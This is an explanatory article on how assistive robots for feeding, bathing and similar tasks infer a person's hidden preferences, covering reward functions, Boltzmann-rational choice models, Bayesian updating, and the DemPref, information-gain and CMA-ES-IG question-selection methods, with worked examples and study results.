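# How assistive robots infer a person's preferences, and why they cannot observe them directly

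## Why a robot cannot read preferences off its sensors

Assistive robots help people with everyday physical tasks such as eating, drinking, washing and dressing. A typical one is a single robot arm, mounted on a wheelchair or standing beside a bed, that holds a fork, a cup or a sponge. Its users may have a spinal cord injury, multiple sclerosis or cerebral palsy, or may be recovering from a stroke. *WAFFLE* (Padmanabha, Jenamani and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of people who need help with eating at around 3.5 million in the United States. The robot has to complete the task in a way that the particular person likes. Cameras and force sensors are a good guide to whether the task is done, but the robot has to infer what the person likes, mostly from how the person behaves. The methods for inferring this come partly from robotics and partly from economics and statistics.

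Padmanabha and colleagues tested a robotic feeding arm with two people in their homes, serving both pieces of banana and strawberry. A man with a spinal cord injury could barely move his head and neck, so the robot had to place the food inside his mouth. A woman with multiple sclerosis preferred the fork to stop outside her mouth so she could take the bite herself. The team's software chose when the arm should come forward, and each person could set its assertiveness from 1 to 5. The man tried 1 and kept it, while the woman tried 1, 3 and 5 before choosing 5. Both called the timing appropriate.

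A camera would have recorded the same success at both meals. He physically needed the food delivered inside his mouth, and his injury may have contributed to the cautious setting too. But the robot could not have worked out, just from fruit reaching a mouth, that it should use a cautious setting for him and a bold one for her.

A *utility function*, which roboticists usually call a *reward function*, gives each way of doing a task a number, higher for what the person likes more. Qin, Ban and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Human-Aware Robot Policies for Adaptive Assistance*, split this number in two. The *task reward* depends only on whether the task gets done. The *preference reward* depends on how it gets done, and it differs between people; for the simulated patients in their study it covers spilled food, contact in the wrong places and excessive force. The person cares about the sum,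 while engineers normally give the robot only the first part:

$$R_{\text{person}} = R_{\text{task}} + R_{\text{preference}}, \qquad R_{\text{robot}} = R_{\text{task}}$$

In the *observation-misalignment problem*, the robot's objective leaves out the person's preference reward because the robot cannot observe it. Suppose two deliveries both succeed and earn 10 for the task, but one presses the fork against the lip, which lowers its value to this person by 4. The person values the deliveries at 10 and 6, but the robot scores both at 10 and takes whichever its planner finds first. More training on the task reward won't help, because a robot that maximises that reward perfectly is still indifferent between the two.

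### A force reading is not a dislike of force

Engineers can cover a robot's arm in pressure-sensitive skin, measure every contact and program the robot to keep the forces low, but these measurements don't show how much a person likes the touch. *Simulating Safe Bite Transfer in Robot-Assisted Feeding with a Soft Head* (2025) searches for the feeding motion that maximises comfort, which it defines as minimal contact force, counting both the peak and the running total. This is a sensible safety rule, but it doesn't always match what people like. In *Hold me or stroke me?*, a robot touched people's forearms at three forces, and they rated 0.4 newtons (roughly the weight of 40 grams) as more pleasant than either 1.5 or 0.05 newtons. The figure for forearms doesn't carry over to feeding, but the result contradicts the assumption that less force is always better.

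The best force also depends on what the touch is for. In *Construction and Application of a Tactile Somatosensory Comfort Model for Scrubbing Tasks*, Xu, Zhai and colleagues (2026) calculated that a bathing robot should scrub with 1.68 newtons, slightly more than the force people liked least when a robot touched their forearms. Some of that difference must come from the tools, since a nylon scrubbing brush feels different. But purpose matters too. *The persuasive power of robot touch* describes an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which people playing hospital patients enjoyed a robot's touch more when it was cleaning their arm than when it had no clear purpose.

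Xu and colleagues could not relate force to comfort from the force sensor alone, so they relied on volunteers' ratings. The volunteers went through 64 combinations of speed and pressure and marked on a printed line how strong each one felt. The team then fitted its model of the physical contact to those marks.

Skin conductance is a standard sign of arousal, but a pleasant surprise can raise it much as an unpleasant one does, so a robot cannot tell from it alone whether a person liked what happened. Chen and colleagues found that it rose in every condition in which their robot touched someone, yet the faces in their published photographs ranged from amused to fearful. The photographs illustrate the problem, but they are only examples, and nobody analysed the videos systematically.

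Madan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *PrioriTouch*, write the gap down in a form that makes it easy to see. Their robot has tactile skin and may touch a person in several places at once while washing them in bed. For each body part $b$, the discomfort at time $t$ is

$$\max\big(0,\; f_t(b) - f^{\max}(b)\big)$$

where $f_t(b)$ is the measured force and $f^{\max}(b)$ is the most force the person finds comfortable there. The skin supplies the first quantity. No instrument supplies the second, which Madan and colleagues treat as unknown. A reading of 4 newtons on the abdomen means no discomfort for someone whose threshold is 5, and 1 newton too much for someone whose threshold is 3.

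The robot should sometimes ask, but people find this kind of preference hard to put into words, and Madan and colleagues warn that what people state in advance can differ from how comfortable they are under real contact. In their study, 11 young adults without mobility limitations could give feedback either by naming a change in force in newtons or by describing how they felt, and 10 preferred describing. Descriptions are easier to give but less exact. When someone says "my stomach hurts a bit", the robot has to reduce the force on the abdomen slightly and guess by how much.

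Bite timing is even harder to describe, because people do much of it without thinking. Padmanabha and colleagues put a motion sensor on a pair of glasses and a microphone against the throat, and trained a model on data from 14 people to predict the seconds until the next bite. Its predictions were off by 2.83 seconds on average, compared with 3.25 for always predicting the mean, so the sensors provided some useful information, but not much. The assertiveness setting then determined how soon before the predicted bite the arm would move in, and the user had to supply it. When the team fixed it at 3 for 15 people without impairments, 13 found the timing appropriate during a social meal, but one participant complained that the robot was "smothering me with food when I was hoping to talk".

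Even a correctly measured preference can go out of date. Jenamani, Silver and colleagues (2025), in *FEAST*, interviewed 21 people who need help with eating. Participants wanted the robot to behave differently when they ate in front of the television than when they ate with other people. They also said that how they liked to interact with a robot would change with their energy during the day and with their condition over the years. Madan and colleagues add that preferences can vary with posture, clothing and fatigue. A single calibration session when a person feels well therefore gives little evidence of what they will want when they are tired.

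### Features, weights and working backwards

If the robot can't measure the preference reward, it can at least give it a shape with a few unknown numbers in it and try to estimate those. The usual shape starts from the *trajectory*, the full sequence of states and actions in one execution of a task: every position of the arm and every movement from plate to mouth. Engineers choose some measurable properties of the trajectory, such as force, speed or spillage, and call them *features*. Each feature gets a *weight* that says how much the person cares about it. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, use the standard linear form, which in plain notation is

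$$R(\xi) = w \cdot \Phi(\xi) = w_1\Phi_1(\xi) + w_2\Phi_2(\xi) + \dots$$

where $\xi$ is the trajectory, $\Phi(\xi)$ lists its features, each added up over the whole movement, and $w$ lists the weights. The robot can compute $\Phi$. Only the person has $w$.

A linear reward can represent many preferences, but which ones depends on the features the designer picks. If the feature is raw force, the reward can only rise with force or fall with it, so no weight makes 0.4 newtons better than both 0.05 and 1.5. A negative weight on the feature "distance from 0.4 newtons" does make 0.4 newtons the best force, but to choose that feature, the designer has to know before the learning starts that people prefer 0.4 newtons.

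*Inverse reinforcement learning* works back from observed behaviour to a reward function that would explain it. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a good *policy*, a rule for what an agent does in each situation. A robot could copy the person's policy directly, and for a fixed routine that may be enough, but a reward function carries over to new situations. In an example from Losey and colleagues, a person pushes a robot arm that is carrying a cup closer to a table. If the robot has learned a weight on distance to the table, it will also stay closer to the next table it passes. Economists want utility functions for much the same reason. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that predicting the effects of a new tax on financial trades requires knowing what traders want, not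 just how they trade today.

Inferring preferences from behaviour is a much older idea than feeding robots. *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (2025) describes revealed preference theory, which the economist Paul Samuelson began in 1938, as asking when a consumer's purchases at given prices are consistent with maximising some payoff. In control engineering, Rudolf Kalman asked in 1964 which objectives would make a given controller optimal, and the field of inverse optimal control grew from that question. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell brought the problem into machine learning in 2000. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) survey the economic and machine-learning work together and find that the two arrived at the same formula for how people choose, despite their separate origins. The largest real-world application they know of estimated route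 preferences for Google Maps from 110 million trips, whereas a feeding robot has only a few meals with one person to learn from.

### Preferences as a hidden part of the state

Losey and colleagues include the unknown weights in a standard model of decision-making. In a *Markov decision process*, an agent takes an action, the state of the world changes with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action, and the agent receives a reward. A *partially observable* Markov decision process is the same except that the agent cannot observe part of the state. The agent instead keeps a *belief*, a probability for each value the hidden part could have, and updates it as evidence comes in.

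Here the robot can observe the arm's position and velocity, but the weights $w$ are a hidden part of the state. If it knew $w$, it would face an ordinary planning problem. Since it doesn't, it has to treat each human action as evidence about $w$, whether or not that action moves the arm.

Whether the robot learns anything about the person's preferences from a push depends on its *observation model*, its assumption about how likely each human action is for each possible $w$. A robot that treats pushes as random disturbances assigns a push the same probability whatever the person wants, so it learns nothing about those preferences even from repeated pushes.

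The model also assumes that $w$ stays constant during a task. This seems harmless for one trip of a fork, but over a week it conflicts with what people described in the interviews by Jenamani and colleagues. Losey and colleagues themselves note that objectives can change from day to day. A robot that starts breakfast with the belief it formed the day before needs some way to become less certain of it.

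### A model of how people choose

The most common observation model is the *Boltzmann-rational model*. It assumes that people choose an option with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use it to interpret nearly every kind of human feedback to robots. In its simplest form, the probability of choosing option $c$ from a set $C$ is

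$$P(c \mid w, C) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta R(c)\big)}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp\big(\beta R(c')\big)}$$

The *rationality parameter* $\beta$ sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At $\beta = 0$ every option is equally likely, which *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) likens to an indifferent person. When $\beta$ is large, the person almost always picks the best option. For two options, the odds of picking the better one are $\exp(\beta \times \text{difference in reward})$. A large part of the model's appeal is that it therefore predicts frequent mistakes when the options are close in reward and few when they are far apart.

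Two different explanations of how people choose lead to this same exponential formula. Jeon and colleagues derive it for someone who settles for good enough, assuming only that the choice falls short of the best by a certain amount on average. On this reading, departures from the best option are lapses. In the economists' version, which Rawat and Rust set out, people choose exactly what is best for them, but the observer misses some of what they are responding to. The difference should matter to an engineer when a person picks the "wrong" delivery, because under the economists' version the apparent mistake may reflect a preference that nobody put on the feature list.

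The denominator, called the *normaliser*, adds up the scores of all the options the person could have chosen, so that the probabilities sum to one. These options are the *choice set*. When a robot shows someone two deliveries and asks which is better, the set has two members and the sum is easy to compute. When a person demonstrates a movement, the set contains every movement they could have made, and the sum becomes an integral over a continuous space of trajectories, as *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions* (2023) explains. Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a real arm, so researchers approximate it. They also have to guess which options belong in the set, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can make the inferred reward worse.

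With the choice model in hand, the robot revises its belief by Bayes' rule:

$$P(w \mid c) = \frac{P(c \mid w)\,P(w)}{\sum_{w'} P(c \mid w')\,P(w')}$$

The robot multiplies its belief in each candidate $w$ by how well that candidate predicted the choice, then divides by the sum of the results so that its beliefs add up to one. This sum runs over things the person might want, unlike the normaliser, which runs over things the person could have done. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, formulated inverse reinforcement learning as a whole in this way, and found that it could recover preferences accurately even from an agent that was not acting optimally on them. The calculation is quick with a short list of candidate weights, and *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward Preferences From Human Demonstrations* (2020) uses such a list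 to estimate $\beta$ along with the weights.

### Two deliveries, worked through

Suppose a robot can deliver a bite gently or quickly. Its features are (gentleness, speed), so the gentle delivery scores (1, 0) and the quick one (0, 1). The robot considers two possible sets of weights for the person: (1, 0) if they care only about gentleness, and (0, 1) if they care only about speed. It initially gives each a probability of 0.5 and assumes $\beta = 2$.

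The person picks the gentle delivery. For someone who cares about gentleness, that option has reward 1 and the other has 0, so the model gives the choice a probability of $e^2/(e^2 + e^0) = 7.39/8.39 \approx 0.88$. For someone who cares about speed, the rewards are swapped and the probability is about 0.12. The prior was even, so the robot's belief that this person cares about gentleness is now 0.88. A second gentle choice multiplies the odds by 7.39 again, to about 55 to 1, and raises the belief to 0.98.

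The robot became nearly certain after only two bites, but that speed depends on assumptions it did not learn from the person. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the first choice would have moved the belief only to 0.62; with $\beta$ at 5, it would have moved it to 0.99. The rule also treats each choice as independent evidence. If the person took the gentle delivery twice because a tremor makes that button easier to hit, the robot would be just as sure of a preference the person may not have. A mismatch between the assumed model and the real person is called *misspecification*. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022), which deals with people who err in consistent ways, adds that where the Boltzmann model can't explain someone's behaviour even when the reward is known, using the model to infer the reward from that behaviour will not find the right one either.

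The choice set matters as much as $\beta$. If the person had chosen from three options, the gentle delivery and two equally quick ones, the first gentle choice would have raised the belief to 0.93, because someone who cares about speed would have passed up two good alternatives. If there is only one option, its probability is 1 whatever the person wants, so the robot should learn nothing about the person's preference when they take it. The man with the spinal cord injury took his food inside the mouth at every bite. If that was his only option, a robot that assumed he had turned down outside-mouth delivery each time would soon be certain that he liked it that way, even though the bites were no evidence of it.

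The belief also does not change when the two deliveries have equal features. Both candidates then give each option a probability of one half, so the belief stays at 0.5 however many choices the robot observes. This can happen even when the person cares a great deal about the difference between the deliveries. One of the people who worked with Jenamani and colleagues wants the arm to pull back after each bite at a social meal so that she can see her companion. If she is offered one delivery that pulls back and another that hovers, both equally gentle and quick, she will choose the first every time. A robot that tracks only gentleness and speed will learn nothing from her choices. A fuller feature list would fix this case, but different utility functions could still produce identical behaviour. When some deliveries do differ in their features, a robot that can choose which ones to compare can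 at least avoid tiring the person with uninformative comparisons.

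## Demonstrations followed by questions: the DemPref experiments

A robot learns slowly even from well-chosen comparisons. Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh (2021) note in *APReL*, the paper on their software library for this kind of learning, that a choice between two trajectories gives the robot at most one bit of information. A demonstration gives far more, because the person determines every position of the arm from start to finish. But steering a seven-joint arm from a keyboard is hard, and the robot can't tell which parts of the movement the person intended.

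Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, combine demonstrations and questions in a method called DemPref. The person first demonstrates the task, which roughly narrows down the weights. The robot then shows pairs of trajectories and asks which one in each pair the person prefers. A robot that only asks questions tends to use most of them to find the right region of weights, which a single demonstration can do. In DemPref, the person's answers can then correct errors caused by their clumsy steering during the demonstration.

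### One demonstration, then questions

The robot's starting belief is uniform over the *unit ball*, the set of all weight vectors with length at most 1. With two features, this is a disc of radius 1, and equal areas of the disc have equal probability. The limit on length matters little, because doubling every weight leaves the ranking of trajectories unchanged.

The person then teleoperates the arm, which means steering it remotely, to produce one or more demonstrations $\xi^D_1, \dots, \xi^D_n$. Palan and colleagues update the belief with

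$$P(w \mid \xi^D_1, \dots, \xi^D_n) \propto \exp\Big(\beta^D \sum_{i=1}^{n} w \cdot \Phi(\xi^D_i)\Big)$$

Here $\beta^D$ is the rationality parameter for demonstrations, which is separate from the one for answers because people usually steer less reliably than they choose between options. Weights that give the demonstrations a high reward become more probable.

To pick a question, DemPref uses a rule called *volume removal*. When the person answers, the robot updates its belief by Bayes' rule. Before it rescales the probabilities to add up to one, their total has shrunk, and the shrinkage is the volume removed. It equals 1 minus the probability that the robot had assigned to the answer, so surprising answers remove the most. The robot looks for the pair of trajectories that removes a lot whichever way the person answers:

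$$\max_{\xi_1, \xi_2} \; \min\big\{\,1 - P(\xi_1),\; 1 - P(\xi_2)\,\big\}$$

where $P(\xi_1)$ is the probability, averaged over the current belief, that the person picks $\xi_1$. The two probabilities add up to one, so the best possible value is one half, which the robot reaches when it considers both answers equally likely.

Finding such a pair means searching over all the movements an arm can make, and the search often stops at a pair that is better than similar pairs but not the best overall. Both trajectories may then be useless to the person. If neither brings food near the mouth, choosing between them reveals little about how the person likes to eat. Palan and colleagues therefore add an optional step called *Iterated Correction*. The robot keeps the demonstration and shows it alongside the two new trajectories, and the person ranks all three. The top-ranked trajectory takes the demonstration's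 place in the next question. Every question then includes at least one trajectory reasonably close to what the person wants, and the stored trajectory tends to improve.

Ranking also gives the robot more information per question. Three options have six possible orders, so a ranking can carry up to 2.6 bits, while picking the best of three carries at most 1.6. In simulation, Palan and colleagues found that the robot learned as much from a ranking of three options as from a choice of the best of five. This is consistent with the bit counts, since picking one of five carries at most 2.3 bits.

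### What one demonstration was worth

The simulations covered highway driving, landing a spacecraft and reaching with the arm of a Fetch, a mobile robot. Palan and colleagues gave each simulated person known weights so that they could measure *alignment*. This is the cosine of the angle between the true weights and the robot's estimate, averaged over the robot's belief. An alignment of 1 means the robot has found the exact direction of the true weights.

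With one demonstration, a robot needed only 10 questions to reach the alignment that otherwise took 30 questions in driving, 35 in landing and 20 in reaching. Starting with three demonstrations instead of one helped further in landing and in the early stages of driving, but it slowed learning in reaching. Palan and colleagues attribute the slower learning to the difficulty of giving good demonstrations with a robot arm. However, an optimiser produced these demonstrations, not a person, so their explanation holds only if the optimiser had this difficulty.

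Iterated Correction helped most when the demonstration was poor. Starting from the worst of 100 driving demonstrations, 10 questions with it achieved more than 25 did without it. Starting from the best, 10 questions with it matched about 20 without it. The landing task showed a similar but weaker pattern. This is encouraging for assistive robots, whose users will often give poor demonstrations, but Palan and colleagues did not use Iterated Correction in their study with people.

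In that study, 15 people each trained a real Fetch arm in two ways, once with ordinary inverse reinforcement learning from five demonstrations and once with DemPref from one demonstration and 15 questions. Palan and colleagues chose these numbers because the two methods reached similar alignment when a simulated person did the training. Participants had to get the gripper as close as possible to a target while avoiding a block and staying low over the table. The team then trained a policy on each learned reward and ran it on the real arm in a different layout from the one used for teaching. Each participant watched three movements from each system and rated them without knowing the learned weights.

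Participants judged that the DemPref robot did the task better, and they would rather use DemPref again (p = 0.02 for both). The robot that learned only from demonstrations often didn't reach for the target because it had put too much weight on avoiding the block. In one test layout, the block was closer to the robot than it had been during teaching, so avoiding the block outweighed reaching the target.

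The result supports adding questions to demonstrations, but it's weaker evidence that the robot learned personal preferences. The experimenters gave everyone the same three goals, so participants could differ only in how they traded them off. A robot that learned the assigned task well would have scored well even if it had learned nothing about the individual.

People did not find DemPref significantly easier to use (p = 0.30), although many had struggled with the keyboard. Training took each person about 30 minutes. The robot took around 45 seconds to generate each question, so participants spent about 11 minutes waiting for the 15 questions, and several complained about the wait. One also found the purpose of the questions "tricky to understand".

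### People may not want what they demonstrate

Better controls would not solve every problem with demonstrations, because people may not want a machine to act as they do. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018), 15 students drove a simulated car. In a later session they rode as passengers while the car drove in four styles: aggressive, defensive, another participant's and their own. The team changed the scenery and smoothed the recorded driving so that the students would not recognise their own driving.

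On the whole, participants preferred a more defensive style than their own (p = 0.01), but they tended to think the style they preferred was their own. On each task, between 80 and 93 percent gave their top rating to the style they thought was closest to how they drove, but around half were wrong about which style that was. Asking these people to demonstrate good driving, or telling the car to copy them, would have produced the wrong style.

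Basu and colleagues found a significant difference on only two of the four driving tasks, and on one task the students on average preferred a style more aggressive than their own. An engineer therefore couldn't apply a fixed correction, such as "drive 10 percent more gently than the demonstration", to everyone. One student complained that the car left too much room, without realising that they had done the same. The simulator also didn't move, which may have changed how fast the car seemed to be going.

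This is a further reason to follow a demonstration with questions. Someone comparing two robot movements judges the robot's behavior rather than performing the task. But the comparison still has to resemble the real experience. The students in Basu and colleagues' study rode in the simulated car, whereas Palan and colleagues' participants watched the arm from outside. Someone who watches two spoons approach a dummy may choose differently from someone who has the spoons in their mouth. A realistic comparison of two feeding styles therefore requires at least two bites.

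### The missing normaliser

The demonstration update above has a mathematical gap. Palan and colleagues start from the Boltzmann-rational model, in which the probability of a demonstration is *proportional* to $\exp(\beta^D w \cdot \Phi(\xi^D))$. For any one $w$, the normaliser is a constant, so it is fine to leave it out when comparing trajectories. But the robot is comparing different values of $w$, and the normaliser changes with $w$. The full update for one demonstration, starting from a uniform belief, is

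$$P(w \mid \xi^D) \propto \frac{\exp\big(\beta^D\, w \cdot \Phi(\xi^D)\big)}{Z(w)}, \qquad Z(w) = \int \exp\big(\beta^D\, w \cdot \Phi(\xi)\big)\, d\xi$$

where the integral runs over every trajectory the person could have demonstrated.

Leaving out $Z(w)$ can reverse the conclusion. Suppose only two deliveries are possible, with features (gentleness, speed). Delivery A scores (1, 2) and delivery B scores (0, 3). The rationality parameter is 1, and the person demonstrates A.

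| | Cares only about gentleness, $w = (1, 0)$ | Cares only about speed, $w = (0, 1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of A | 1 | 2 |
| Reward of B | 0 | 3 |
| Score for A without the normaliser | $e^1 = 2.72$ | $e^2 = 7.39$ |
| Score for A with the normaliser | $e^1/(e^1 + e^0) = 0.73$ | $e^2/(e^2 + e^3) = 0.27$ |

If the robot starts with even odds, it ends up 73 percent sure that the person cares about speed when it leaves out the normaliser, and 73 percent sure that they care about gentleness when it includes it. The second answer is sensible because B was faster, so someone who cared only about speed would probably have chosen B. Without the normaliser, the robot treats A's speed as evidence that the person cares about speed, even though A was slower.

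More data makes this error worse. After five demonstrations of A, the robot without the normaliser would favour speed by 148 to 1, even though each demonstration was evidence for gentleness. Its answer also depends on where the speed scale places zero. If an engineer subtracts 2 from both speeds, the deliveries become (1, 0) and (0, 1), and this robot switches to favouring gentleness. The full update gives the same answer on either scale.

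Questions can correct the error, because DemPref's model of how people answer them does include a normaliser. Suppose the robot has made the mistake in the table and now asks the person to choose between A and B, again with a rationality parameter of 1. If the person picks A, the odds go back to even, so the question has only undone the effect of the demonstration.

The omission does no harm to the direction of the estimate if $Z(w)$ is the same in every direction, for instance when the features of the possible trajectories are spread evenly around zero. There is also a cheap partial fix. When $\beta^D$ is small, the full update is approximately

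$$P(w \mid \xi^D) \propto \exp\big(\beta^D\, w \cdot (\Phi(\xi^D) - \bar\Phi)\big)$$

where $\bar\Phi$ is the average of the features over all possible trajectories. The engineer can estimate that average from a sample and subtract it. In the example the average is (0.5, 2.5), so A becomes (0.5, −0.5), which correctly counts for gentleness and against speed.

In the later journal version, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) print the same update, still without the normaliser, in both the derivation and the final algorithm. They say that DemPref can work with other models of how people demonstrate. Their default $\beta^D$ is only 0.02, at which the robot in the example would be 50.5 percent sure of speed without the normaliser and 49.5 percent sure with it. The error would be tiny, but the robot would also learn very little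 from the demonstration. Both the error and the information would grow with larger feature values.

It is unclear how much the omission affected the experiments. One demonstration sped up learning in all three simulated tasks, so the omission did not prevent demonstrations from helping there. But it could help explain why three demonstrations were worse than one in the reaching task. It might also have contributed to the excessive weight on avoiding the block in the study with people, if the team used the same update for the robot that learned only from demonstrations. When the block is far away, every possible movement scores high on distance from it, which looks like a strong wish to keep away if there is no normaliser. Neither paper tests this. The omission also matters for the simulated feeding study by Qin and colleagues, which reuses the update.

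### Questions that a person can answer

Bıyık and colleagues found a flaw in volume removal, which can give a useless question the best possible score. Suppose the robot shows the same trajectory twice and asks which one the person prefers. The two options have equal features, so the answer cannot change the robot's belief. But each answer has probability one half, so the question removes half the volume, which is the maximum.

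In practice the robot may not show two identical trajectories, but it can show two that a person can hardly tell apart. Bıyık and colleagues replace volume removal with *information gain*, which measures how much the robot expects an answer to reduce its uncertainty about $w$:

$$I = H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}_{w}\big[H(\text{answer} \mid w)\big]$$

$H$ is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is high when the robot can't predict the person's answer. The second is high when the answer would be almost random even if the robot knew the person's weights. A good question is therefore easy for the person to answer, but its answer is hard for the robot to predict.

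With the same even odds as in the earlier example and a rationality parameter of 2, volume removal gives the choice between the gentle and the quick delivery a score of one half, the same score it gives to showing the gentle delivery twice. Information gain gives the choice 0.47 bits and the repeated delivery zero.

To test this with people, Bıyık and colleagues asked participants 15 questions of each kind in random order. Fifteen people did this for a simulated car and a simulated robot that tosses objects into baskets, and 12 did it with the real Fetch arm. In all three settings, participants found the information-gain questions easier. For the car and the tossing robot, they also preferred the behaviour learned from those questions. However, participants had first ranked the features by importance, to encourage them to answer consistently, and people who are still working out what they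 like may find the same questions harder.

Bıyık and colleagues also let simulated people answer "About Equal", which reduced wrong answers and sped up learning. They proved that under the Boltzmann-rational model, a robot gains at least as much information by taking demonstrations before asking questions as it does in the reverse order, because it can use the demonstrations to choose better questions. In simulation, taking demonstrations first had a small but consistent advantage.

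The robot also needs a rule for when to stop asking questions. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from each question's information gain, and the robot stops when the penalty exceeds the gain for every remaining question. This rule is optimal if the penalty is set correctly, but they tuned it on simulated people. For real users, someone still has to decide how much information justifies another minute of a tired person's attention.

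Researchers have also tried to reduce the waiting time more directly. Bıyık and colleagues prepared 500,000 possible questions in advance, so that the robot could search a list instead of planning new movements. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) describes methods that generate several questions at once. The individually best questions tend to be near-copies of each other, so these methods also look for variety. The robot spends less time computing each question, but the person has to answer more of them, because the later questions in a batch are chosen without knowing the earlier answers. For someone who finds answering tiring, the extra questions may outweigh the time saved.

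A robot can also get more information from each answer. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) covers several richer answer formats, including a slider that shows *how much* the person prefers one trajectory and labels such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". Each format takes the person a little more effort.

### Letting the person see the robot improve

Someone teaching a robot that chooses its questions for information gain could reasonably conclude that it is learning nothing. The robot learns most from options that its current estimate rates equally. As that estimate gets close to the truth, the person also starts to find the options about equally good overall, and they are often mediocre. In *Improving through Interaction*, Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that the average true reward of the options such a robot showed to simulated people stayed around zero, even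 as its estimate of their weights improved.

Their alternative, CMA-ES-IG, builds on CMA-ES, a standard search method. The robot keeps a cloud of candidate behaviours in feature space, described by a centre and a spread in each direction. It shows the person a few behaviours from the cloud to rank. The centre then moves towards the ones they ranked highly, and the cloud stretches in directions that have led to improvement. The options get better over time, but plain CMA-ES often draws several from near the centre, and people struggle to rank behaviours that look alike.

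CMA-ES-IG fixes this by drawing many candidates, sorting them into as many clusters as there are options to show, and showing the middle of each cluster. "IG" stands for information gain, but this version spreads the options out as a quick substitute for calculating it, because people rank dissimilar behaviours more reliably. After every ranking, the robot also updates its belief about the person's weights, using the same ranking model as Palan and colleagues.

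Dennler and colleagues compared the methods on 100 simulated people, each of whom gave 30 rankings of four options. The table shows alignment averaged over the whole session, and the time needed to generate one question.

| Number of features | Alignment, information gain | Alignment, CMA-ES-IG | Time, information gain | Time, CMA-ES-IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.4 s | 0.004 s |
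| 8 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.8 s | 0.004 s |
| 16 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 2.3 s | 0.004 s |
| 32 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 6.3 s | 0.005 s |

Information gain learned the weights more accurately than CMA-ES-IG with few features but less accurately with many, although neither method did well with 32. CMA-ES-IG showed better options for every number of features tested.

Fourteen people then taught two real robots. A JACO arm, a model that people with limited mobility often use, handed them a marker, a cup or a spoon. A small tabletop robot called Blossom made happy, sad or angry gestures. Participants taught for five minutes with each method, according to an earlier report on the same study, *Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2024). They ranked three behaviours at a time and could save a favourite to look at again, a feature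 the team added after pilot participants asked for it.

Participants rated CMA-ES-IG 5.5 for ease of use on a scale from 0 to 8, compared with 5.1 for information gain and 4.9 for plain CMA-ES. Only the difference between CMA-ES-IG and plain CMA-ES was significant. Participants also perceived the robot as adapting more with CMA-ES-IG than with the other two methods. When they ranked the methods from 0 (worst) to 2 (best), CMA-ES-IG averaged 1.5, plain CMA-ES 0.9 and information gain 0.6.

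So the participants liked information gain least, even though the robots had only four and six features, a range in which that method had learned most accurately in simulation. The accuracy gap may not have mattered much in practice, since it was less than 0.02 in simulations of a spacecraft, a car and a robot's face, each with four features. Dennler and colleagues could not check how accurately any method had learned the real participants' preferences, because nobody knows a real person's true weights, so the study shows only which teaching process people preferred.

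In the DemPref study, much of the burden of answering was waiting for the next question. In the handover study, the robot chose its options in under a second, and people spent most of their time watching and ranking. Each handover lasted 9 seconds, so watching three took 27 seconds, and people could complete at most 11 rankings in five minutes. Clearly different options make each ranking easier, and visible progress may make people more willing to continue, but neither shortens the movements.

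All 14 participants were university students aged 19 to 32, who ranked the behaviours by dragging boxes around a screen. Dennler and colleagues want to test the method next with people who have motor impairments, who might answer by eye gaze, by voice or with a breath-operated sip-and-puff switch. Answering in these ways takes more effort, and the robot is more likely to misread the answers, so a method that needs 10 easy rankings from a student could exhaust the people it is meant to help.

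## A simulated patient with hidden preferences

A simulated person never tires and cannot get hurt, so a robot can practise on one for thousands of meals. Researchers can also write down the simulated person's utility function, hide it from the robot and use it afterwards to score the robot, which they can't do with a real person. But in the simulator that much of this work builds on, the robot originally received the person's preferences as part of its reward.

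### One reward for two learners

*Assistive Gym* (Erickson, Gangaram and colleagues, 2019) simulates six tasks: scratching an itch, bathing in bed, drinking, eating, dressing, and lifting an arm that hangs off the bed. Small particles represent food and water. Each trial lasts 20 seconds, divided into 200 steps. The software randomly gives the simulated person a tremor, weak joints or a limited range of motion. The helper is one of four commercial robots: the PR2, Jaco, Baxter or Sawyer.

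At every step, the simulator calculates a preference reward from the state $s$:

$$r_H(s) = -\sum_i \alpha_i\, \omega_i\, C_i(s)$$

Each $C_i$ is a cost, $\omega_i$ is its weight, and $\alpha_i$ is a switch, 1 if the cost applies to the task and 0 if it doesn't. There are seven costs:

| Cost | Default weight |
|---|---|
| Fast movement of the robot's hand | 0.25 |
| Force away from the target, such as the mouth | 0.01 |
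| Force above 10 newtons near the target | 0.05 |
| Food or water spilled on the person | 1 |
| Food or water entering the mouth at high speed | 1 |
| Clothing pressing on the body | 0.01 |
| High pressure from a large tool | 0.01 |

If the simulator measures force in newtons, spilling one particle carries the same penalty as applying 100 newtons in the wrong place for one step. Erickson and colleagues offer these weights as a baseline, not as measurements of anyone's preferences.

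The robots learned by trial and error with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. At first the simulated person held still. Erickson and colleagues then let a second learning program move the person's arm or head and trained the two programs together, a method they call *co-optimisation*. The simulated person learned to help, for instance by turning an arm over so that the Jaco could scratch underneath it. The best robot's success rate rose by an average of 30 percentage points across the five tasks they compared, and it improved in every one. It went from 24 to 81 percent in bed bathing and from 26 to 89 percent in dressing.

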